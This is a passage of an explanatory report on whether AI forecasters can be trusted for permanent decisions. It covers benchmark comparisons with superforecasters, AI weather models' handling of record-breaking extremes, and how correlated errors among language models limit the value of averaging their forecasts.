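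Forecasters with the same average score can make different kinds of errors. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Someone with a single question would probably have got a better answer from the professionals, but with some risk of a much worse one.

### Disputes over the comparison

In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim that AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they would normally discuss questions in teams and respond to news.

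The age of the human forecasts matters because the AI systems have answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, notes that 39 superforecasters answered on one day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute has to adjust everyone's scores for question difficulty, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. The published scores are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because of how the index adjusts for the difficulty of new questions.

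Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a climate record can settle those, so they seem a poor test of judgment about new situations. Alur and colleagues similarly criticize questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings, which matter little to policy.

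The comparison favors the human forecasters in one respect. A reader of the post by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that it compares one AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This matters less for systems such as Cassi's, which combine several models.

FutureEval best addresses the complaint about old human forecasts because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led by a large margin. In the two seasons of 2026, the lead was too small to distinguish from luck, so an outdated baseline probably does not explain the ForecastBench result.

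The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that more human forecasts were coming. Until the institute publishes them, any claim that AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench relies on their answers from 2024.

Superforecasters have since done well elsewhere, with an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races the day before the November election, compared with 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). One race was still too close to call, but superforecasters would be ahead whoever won it. The comparison included no AI system. The 16 races are also weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be, because a national swing affects them all. Superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan a higher chance of winning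 than Polymarket did, and all three won.

### Forecasting without a market price

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a forecaster can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus calculated that doing this would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions. Superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6, but about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard do no better than copying the price would.

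Dominus then tested 527 entries against the price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because a forecaster who is no better than the price will still appear to beat it about 2.5% of the time. Around 90 entries scored close enough to the price that they may have been no better or worse than it. Two of those appeared to beat the price, about as many as would be expected from luck alone.

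Those two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Other people had singled both out weeks before the analysis, so Dominus thinks it fair to consider their results without the correction. The uncorrected p-values are 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters, which is reasonable evidence that both add information beyond the price.

Good Judgment suspects that AI systems mostly repackage what markets already show. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did only as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Dominus replies that a forecast's similarity to a price does not show how the model reached it, and that the superforecasters saw the prices too. Alur and colleagues found that Bridgewater's system was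 slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions with active trading, but that combining the two beat the market alone, so the system must have contributed some information of its own.

More importantly for the council, there is no betting market on its sea wall. ForecastBench's organisers gave their own basic models the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Specialised systems have research tools that those models lacked and would presumably do much better, but they have not gone through the same comparison.

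Dataset questions come from long series of regular measurements and do not depend on a betting market. Seventeen entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary table of these questions in July. A ten-year forecast for one particular sea wall may have neither a market price nor a long series of measurements behind it, and would then be unlike the questions in either half of the test.

### Questions about the distant future

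Test questions have to resolve soon so that the answers can be scored. Questions in the spring 2026 FutureEval season concerned events between January and May. Typical examples were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the answers nearly settled. By contrast, a council deciding whether to move a town faces a question that will not resolve for ten years and on which informed people disagree.

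Test questions also need exact wording. In a July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and another 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. "The defences fail" is at least as ambiguous. An engineer might count a few centimetres of water coming over the wall as a failure, while the council meant the destruction of the town. If the forecaster's 80% refers to the engineer's kind of failure and the loss of 100 refers to the council's, multiplying them gives a meaningless answer.

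Even for human forecasters, there is little evidence on whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Some evidence comes from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Over three years, then, a proven forecasting record helped about as much as knowledge of the subject, though the comparison does not show that either helped much.

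A much larger study covered about a million forecasts from four platforms, made over periods from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, overall, events happened about as often as predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. These were collective forecasts, and AI systems may have different biases.

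AI forecasters may have one advantage on long-range questions. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, while an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. De Neufville works with the forecasting company Preseen, but wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. An AI system might examine the history of every sea wall on record, which no council has time to do. How much that helps depends on whether the records show what happened to the walls.

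### What would happen if the town moved

A council also needs to know what its own decision would change, such as whether residents would find work at the new site and how many would refuse to go. These conditional questions are harder to test because the condition has to come true before anyone can score the answer. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. They hope to have a better measure within a few months.

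Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a town council deciding whether to relocate. Suppose 100 towns have weak sea walls, half of which will fail, and 100 have strong walls, a tenth of which will fail. Councils tend to relocate when they know their wall is weak, so 80 of the towns with weak walls move and only 20 of those with strong walls do. The old wall then fails in 42% of the towns that relocate and 18% of the towns that stay. A forecaster who gave those two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a council would be wrong to conclude that relocating makes walls fail, because moving people doesn't affect the wall.

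The council can avoid this mistake by asking about weak and strong walls separately. Half of weak walls fail whether or not the town moves. Real cases involve many such conditions, and Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could handle far more of them than people can. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which would be too many for a team of human forecasters, but software would need only a little more computing to handle them. At least one company does something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. This method cannot correct for a condition that nobody thought to include.

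Causal forecasts are hard to check because a real town either moves or stays, and nobody sees the result of the other choice. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This should show whether AI systems can separate cause from correlation in a game. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in the real world, which is plausible but untested.

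### Telling 1% from 3%

Many permanent decisions depend on small probabilities. If a precaution costs 2% of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is 3% but not when it is 1%. If one forecaster gives every event of a certain kind a 1% chance and another gives 3%, the only way to tell from their records who is right is to count how many of the events happen.

- After 100 questions, the expected number of events is 1 if the first forecaster is right and 3 if the second is. Someone who took two or more events as a sign of 3% would be wrong about 26% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and about 19% of the time if it were 3%.
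- After 500 questions, the expected numbers are 5 and 15. With the line at ten events, the chances of a mistake fall to about 3% and 7%.

Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 500 resolved questions. Telling 1% from 2.2% with similar confidence takes about 1,100. The questions must also be independent and of the same kind, and there may never be 500 comparable cases of a government facing a given permanent decision.

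Leaderboards barely penalize this sort of error. Whichever forecaster is right, their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017, a gap more than forty times as large, which the institute equated with about a year of AI progress. A forecaster could give 1% whenever the right answer was 3% and barely fall in the rankings, but a council that relied on those forecasts would skip precautions it ought to take.

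### Was Alexander entitled to reject the forecasts?

The forecasts that Alexander declined to accept were in this range. They were about a US-China treaty that Alexander's movement was working towards, which would slow AI development and use cryptography to verify what data centres were doing. A system from the company FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%.

Alexander has some reason to think that AI forecasters are probably not good at such a question. The treaty would be a one-off event, and no forecaster has a record on hundreds of similar questions. Alexander adds that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, during the year. AI solved one in September. One miss at 5% is weak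 evidence, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. If AI keeps advancing faster than forecasters expect, governments may become more willing to restrain it.

However, predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting what two rival governments will sign. Doubt about a forecaster is also a reason to fall back on the base rate, and the base rate for rivals signing new treaties with intrusive verification is presumably low as well.

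The trust weight shows how much the objection can change the combined probability. Suppose Alexander gives half weight to the 1% forecast and half to some other estimate. If the other estimate is 10%, the combined probability is 5.5%. For the combined probability to reach 20%, the other estimate would have to be 39%, and Alexander would need positive evidence for a number that high, which the weaknesses of AI forecasters do not provide.

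Alexander therefore had reason to doubt that the chance was 1% rather than, say, 5%, but no good reason to disregard the forecasts altogether. Continuing to work for the treaty is easier to defend, because it can make sense even if the forecasts are right. A donor needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, and neither system was asked that. If the treaty would be worth 1,000 times what the campaign costs, the campaign needs to raise the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. A published forecast of 1% could also lower the chance by discouraging donors. The movement can act on weaker evidence than a council that has to move a whole town at once, because it can stop spending next year if the treaty looks hopeless.

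### A possible ceiling on forecasting

Some of the error in any forecast comes from chance, and no improvement in AI will remove it. Suppose a forecaster somehow knew that an event had exactly a 70% chance of happening. The expected Brier score would be

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

and nobody could improve on it. In general, the lowest possible expected score is p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. Forecasters call this irreducible error.

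Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, think the best human forecasters are already close to this limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. Superforecasters have a Brier score of about 0.10 on ForecastBench. If the lowest possible score on those questions is 0.09, AI systems have almost no room to outperform them, but if it is 0.03, there is plenty of room.

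Nobody can measure the limit directly, and it depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a toss-up to someone who reads the national papers may look much less uncertain to someone who has studied every district. De Neufville says that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one tournament question, Preseen's system worked through Amharic PDFs of election results from the Ethiopian election board's site. If people miss many such facts, some of the error that seems to come from chance actually comes from ignorance, and AI could reduce it.

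Past progress has been a fairly good guide so far. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a likely range from January 2026 to November 2027, and it announced probable parity in July. Forecasters who relied on judgment expected AI to take longer to surpass superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. They may still be right, because matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, and the trend could stop at the human level.

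FutureEval should help to settle whether AI forecasting has a ceiling. The bots' score rose from −20 in the second quarter of 2025 to roughly zero in 2026, which one would expect by now with or without a ceiling. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is one, the score should stay near zero. In July, Alexander estimated that the bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month on another Metaculus scale, and he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck, so it does not yet show that progress has stalled. The results may also become harder to interpret, because the best human forecasters already use AI for research, and better AI could raise their scores too.

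Waiting for a better forecaster would help a council only if the extra skill applied to sea walls. FutureEval cannot establish that, because its questions resolve within months. A system could far outperform professional forecasters on those questions and still do no better than the base rate at predicting which walls will last ten years.

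## Do AI forecasts hold up in conditions never seen before?

If a council asks an AI model whether its sea wall would survive a storm larger than any on record, the model has to forecast conditions outside its training data. Weather is the best field for testing whether AI models can do this, because forecasters cover the whole world every day and soon learn how each forecast turned out. Scientists can also compare AI models with physics-based models, whose equations apply to unprecedented weather as much as to ordinary weather.

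### Hiding the strongest storms

The most direct test is to remove the extremes from a model's training data and then ask it to forecast one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They trained several versions on weather from 1979 to 2015:

- one with the full record
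- one without any moment when there was a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5, which removed a quarter of the data
- one without a random quarter of the data, but with all the strong cyclones left in
- two without the strong cyclones of a single ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They then tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. The versions with strong storms in their training data predicted this fairly well, though about a day late. The version without them predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3, and nothing in its output suggested that this was wrong.

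The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the researchers started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The version trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as the full one, so having less data was not the cause.

FourCastNet did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one region. Both versions trained this way predicted that every Category 5 storm they were tested on in the affected region would intensify, and many of the predicted storms reached Category 5. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as the full version. FourCastNet could therefore apply some of what it had learned in one ocean to another.

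This worked only for storms of the same kind. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of examples of equally low air pressure from storms outside the tropics, but they did not help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones are driven by heat released from condensing moisture.

The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

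### A year of broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on real records instead of retraining one. They divided the world's land into small cells and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records about 163,000 times for heat, 33,000 for cold and 53,000 for wind. (A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.)

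The paper compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES. Over the whole year, all three forecast wind more accurately than HRES, and GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature more accurately. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length, and its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI forecasts were generally too cool for record heat, too warm for record cold and too weak for record wind. They also predicted too few records.

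*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the correlation between whether a two-day forecast predicted a record and whether one occurred. A perfect forecaster would have a correlation of 1.

| Type of record | HRES | The three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
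| Wind | 0.56 | 0.21 to 0.31 |

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap, meaning the forecasts behave as if they cannot go far beyond the most extreme value in the training data. If a model's forecasts stopped exactly at the old record, the error would equal the margin, so beating the record by four degrees would produce an error of four degrees.

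### Winning on average and losing in an emergency

A model can have this fault and still rank first because records are rare. Fewer than one in a thousand temperatures in the 2020 test were heat records. Suppose one model is typically wrong by 1 degree, but by 5 degrees when a record is broken, while another is typically wrong by 1.2 degrees, but by 2 degrees for records. If one case in a thousand is a record, their average errors are about 1.00 and 1.20 degrees. The first model looks better on average, but a city deciding whether to open emergency shelters should prefer the second.

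The errors may also have a cause unrelated to training data. GraphCast and similar models give a single forecast, and their developers train them to minimise the squared error, which is done best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, and the record is 41. The best single forecast is 40. Days that beat the record average 43 degrees, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low on those days. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, the high is 44 and the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The error therefore grows with the margin even when the forecast is the best one possible.

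HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which may include an extreme, rather than averaging in this way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that comparing HRES with forecasts that do average is unfair.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried raising all the forecasts by adjustable amounts, which should help a model whose only fault is forecasting too low. HRES still gave fewer false alarms than the AI models for any given share of records caught. They also expected AI ensembles, which forecast a range of outcomes, to struggle with records because these ensembles learn from the same history.

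### Do newer models have the same problem?

Two studies from October 2026 tested that prediction, and for temperature it was mostly wrong. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, so anyone relying on those forecasts would have had no warning. The AI ensembles missed between 9 and 21% of the records in this way. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's misses to a similar level, but its Brier scores were still worse.

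Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also from 2022. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat (by 18 to 34%) and cold (by 34 to 41%). On wind, three were 16 to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of a larger model, was 29% worse. The advantages generally shrank for longer forecasts.

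Models can also improve these scores by not predicting records that don't happen. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat came from cases where no record was broken. When a heat record was broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than ECMWF's on a measure of the whole forecast. Fewer false alarms help a city that pays for each evacuation, but they don't show that the model would predict the next disaster. The results for cold were more reassuring, since all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's when the most extreme cold records were broken.

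There is least evidence about the largest extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues' most demanding heat test included only 28 cases, some of which may have come from the same heatwave. In that test, two of the AI ensembles gave about two thirds of the correct probability, and the other two gave more than twice the correct probability. ECMWF's ensemble gave about eight times the correct probability.

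The result also depends on which data count as the truth. ECMWF produces more than one reconstruction of past weather. Wessel and colleagues found about 796,000 heat records for 2022 in one and 623,000 in another, with only 317,000 in common. Their AI ensembles clearly beat ECMWF's forecasts when judged against the first, but did worse on some measures when judged against the second. The AI ensembles also did better when judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although even they missed about half of the station records.

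Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older single-forecast models and found that changing the reference data could reverse the rankings for temperature. HRES kept its advantage in predicting the strength of record winds whichever data they used. Zhang and colleagues' finding is therefore best supported for wind and for models that give a single forecast. It does not show that AI models in general fail when conditions exceed local records.

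Both studies are consistent with the experiment that removed strong cyclones from the training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary in another. When London reached a new high in July 2022, the AI ensembles had already trained on hotter days in other cities. In the cyclone experiment, the training data had no storm like Lee from any ocean. For a user, it matters more whether the training data includes a similar event from anywhere than whether the event would set a local record.

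Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrid models, which combine physical equations with learned components, will cope better with events that are new to every region. FourCastNet broke a basic physical relationship between wind and pressure even when it had trained on strong storms and could forecast them, so enforcing that relationship might not have helped it forecast storms missing from its training data. Sun and colleagues think it more promising to simulate extreme storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data.

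### AI and the hurricanes of 2025 and 2026

AI models have forecast recent hurricanes very well. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest number on record. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the US National Hurricane Center's review of the season, found that Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead slightly better than the center's own forecasts did. The two were about equal at predicting intensity.

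In 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the center's at five days, according to preliminary figures to early September in Lowry (2026), *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Its intensity forecasts were again only about as accurate as the center's. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near Destin in October, DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The main physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late. This is only one storm, the sole Atlantic hurricane of the year according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

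AI's greater success with tracks than with intensity fits the results of the experiment. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. Its intensity depends on processes inside the storm, and AI models have few examples of these from strong storms. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AIFS, which is also better at tracks than at intensity, showed essentially no skill on intensity in 2025. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by about two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction does not yet apply to the ensemble.

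These seasons do not show that DeepMind's model can forecast a kind of storm missing from its training data. Its developers trained it on about 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), and those years include many Category 5 storms. Hurricane Polo, later in the 2026 season, may be a harder test. Its central pressure fell to 892 millibars, the second lowest on record in the eastern Pacific, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). But the storm with the lowest pressure, Patricia in 2015, also occurred during those 45 years.

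### How to stress test a forecaster

Anyone with access to a model's training process can copy the method:

1. Decide what counts as extreme before looking at any results.
2. Remove those cases, and similar cases from other places, then retrain the model from scratch.
3. Train another version with the same number of ordinary cases removed, to check that any loss of skill does not simply come from having less data.
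4. Test both versions on the extremes and on ordinary cases, counting false alarms as well as misses.
5. Compare the results with those of a model that fails for different reasons.

This method resembles scenario discovery, but it looks for conditions in which the forecaster, rather than the plan, fails. It can require a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, each taking about a week on four powerful chips, and newer models require more. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that the company was making its cyclone model open source, which may help outsiders test it.

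The fifth step matters because nothing in the failing FourCastNet version's output showed that it was failing. If one model predicts a Category 3 storm and another predicts Category 5, an emergency manager knows that at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement does not show which model to believe, and the physics-based one is not always right, since physics-based models were the ones that missed Isaias. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel.

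Suppose the invented town's forecaster has no records of storms as large as those the wall will soon face, and it gives a 10% chance of failure when the true figure is 50%. The base rate of 20% comes from the same mild history, so it is also too low. However the council weights the two, it will act on a probability between 10% and 20%. If it has to choose at once between relocating and staying, it will stay, with an expected loss of 50, when relocating would have meant a loss of 40. New conditions are a reason to doubt the base rate as well as the forecast, so falling back on the base rate is not necessarily the careful choice.

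Engineers can make a separate, physics-based forecast for the town by calculating the force of a larger wave and comparing it with the strength of the wall. If they put the chance of failure at 60% and the AI puts it at 10%, the council has a strong reason to pay for an inspection before relying on either forecast.

### Wars, recessions and other firsts

Political and economic forecasters have no equations like those that describe the atmosphere. Economists build models from theories of how households and firms behave, but they usually have to estimate the details from past data, and behaviour can change in a crisis. People, unlike the weather, also react to forecasts. A prediction that a bank will collapse may cause customers to withdraw their money.

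Extreme events are also harder to withhold from a language model. A developer cannot easily remove the 2008 financial crisis from the training data, because millions of later documents mention it or reflect its effects. Retraining a leading model for each test would also be very expensive. Researchers could run such tests on smaller statistical models, for example by training a conflict model without any war above a certain death toll and then testing it on the wars left out. The results would show how well the smaller model forecasts wars larger than any in its training data, but they might not apply to a language model trained on thousands of books about war.

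Simulated worlds may be the best substitute, since researchers can produce crises there that no model has read about. In an early example, Merrill and colleagues tested models on strategy games and found that more capable ones extended rapid growth too far. Weather models err in the opposite direction, with a soft cap on the extremes they forecast. An institution therefore cannot adjust AI forecasts upwards on the assumption that they underestimate extremes in every field.

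Experience from other places may still help when an event is new to one place. A model trained without strong Atlantic storms could learn from Pacific ones, and a forecast of a country's first debt default could draw on the many other countries that have defaulted. Deciding which cases are alike is difficult, though. Meteorologists know why a tropical cyclone differs from a winter storm with the same air pressure, but economists might disagree about whether a run on a digital currency works like a bank run in the 1930s. A forecaster's record on one may be a poor guide to how well they would forecast the other.

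Tests on real events will also take much longer. Zhang and colleagues had about 250,000 broken weather records from a single year, while governments may see only a few comparable political crises in a generation. Organisers of forecasting tests could make a modest improvement by labelling in advance the questions whose answers could fall outside anything on record, and reporting scores on those separately. For now, an institution facing an unprecedented political or economic event has little direct evidence for a high trust weight, however well its forecaster does on ordinary questions.

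## Does agreement between AI models count as independent evidence?

An institution that doubts one AI forecaster can easily ask several more. If the invented town's council asked five AI models and all of them gave an 80% chance that the wall would fail, most people would find that more convincing than a single forecast. How much more convincing it should be depends on whether the models would have agreed even if they were wrong.

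### Why averaging helps

If forecasters make unrelated mistakes, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel in the average. With n independent and unbiased forecasters, the typical error of the average is proportional to 1/√n, so averaging four forecasts gives half the typical error of one.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact rule that the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Suppose one model gives 60%, another gives 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast is 75%, with a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the two forecasts, because each is 0.15 from their average.

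When the members of a group disagree, their average forecast is more accurate than the typical member's, though it may not be more accurate than the best member's. If every model gives 80%, the average is also 80%, so averaging doesn't improve accuracy.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose that n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and that any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average error is

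v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For m independent forecasters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 10 models | 274 models | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 274 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

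At a correlation of 0.5, ten models provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones, and adding 264 more makes almost no difference. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share on every question, which averaging cannot reduce.

### How correlated AI errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. At 0.77, three models provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. All three also gave probabilities that were, on average, 7 to 14 percentage points too high.

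The 0.77 correlation overstates how far the models share mistakes, because part of every error is chance. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points, although neither made a mistake. Metaculus's human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, while the models averaged about 0.175, so chance can explain at most about half of the models' squared error. Removing that much leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The models were also older and had no search tool, and newer systems that do their own research may differ more from one another.

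Questions about fixed quantities avoid the problem of chance. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions about quantities that people can only estimate. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were about as informative as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be about as informative as 1.65. Combining thirty answers from one model typically cut the error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question.

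Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if drawn towards an answer of about a million. This pattern explained only about 17% of the error the models shared, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

These were fairly small models, but better ones may not be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

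Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can also agree more than expected because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. But why the models fail together matters little to someone relying on their vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

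Other kinds of forecasting models also make correlated errors. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined many teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), most of the models belonged to a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95. The combined forecast improved on the baseline by 34%, but it could have improved by 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased.

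### When many institutions use the same models

Institutions that never consult each other can also make the same errors if they rely on the same algorithm. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting one crop everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide.

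Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that gap is harmless, because firms that judge accurately tend to reject the same weak candidates.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the problem of many decision-makers using the same algorithm is less serious than critics suppose. They doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, in decisions such as hiring and lending. The worry seems stronger when many governments make permanent decisions at about the same time, since none can learn from another's mistake before acting.

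### What the 274 bots show

According to Wilson, the team of all 274 bots in the summer 2026 round of FutureEval scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. The larger team's members were much weaker on average, so the gap doesn't show that a larger and more varied crowd is worse than a small one.

Metaculus looked at more team sizes in the spring. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores got worse beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. Metaculus takes a team's median on yes-or-no questions, so a few good bots cannot outweigh a weaker majority. If ten bots say 80% and thirty say 50%, the median is 50%.

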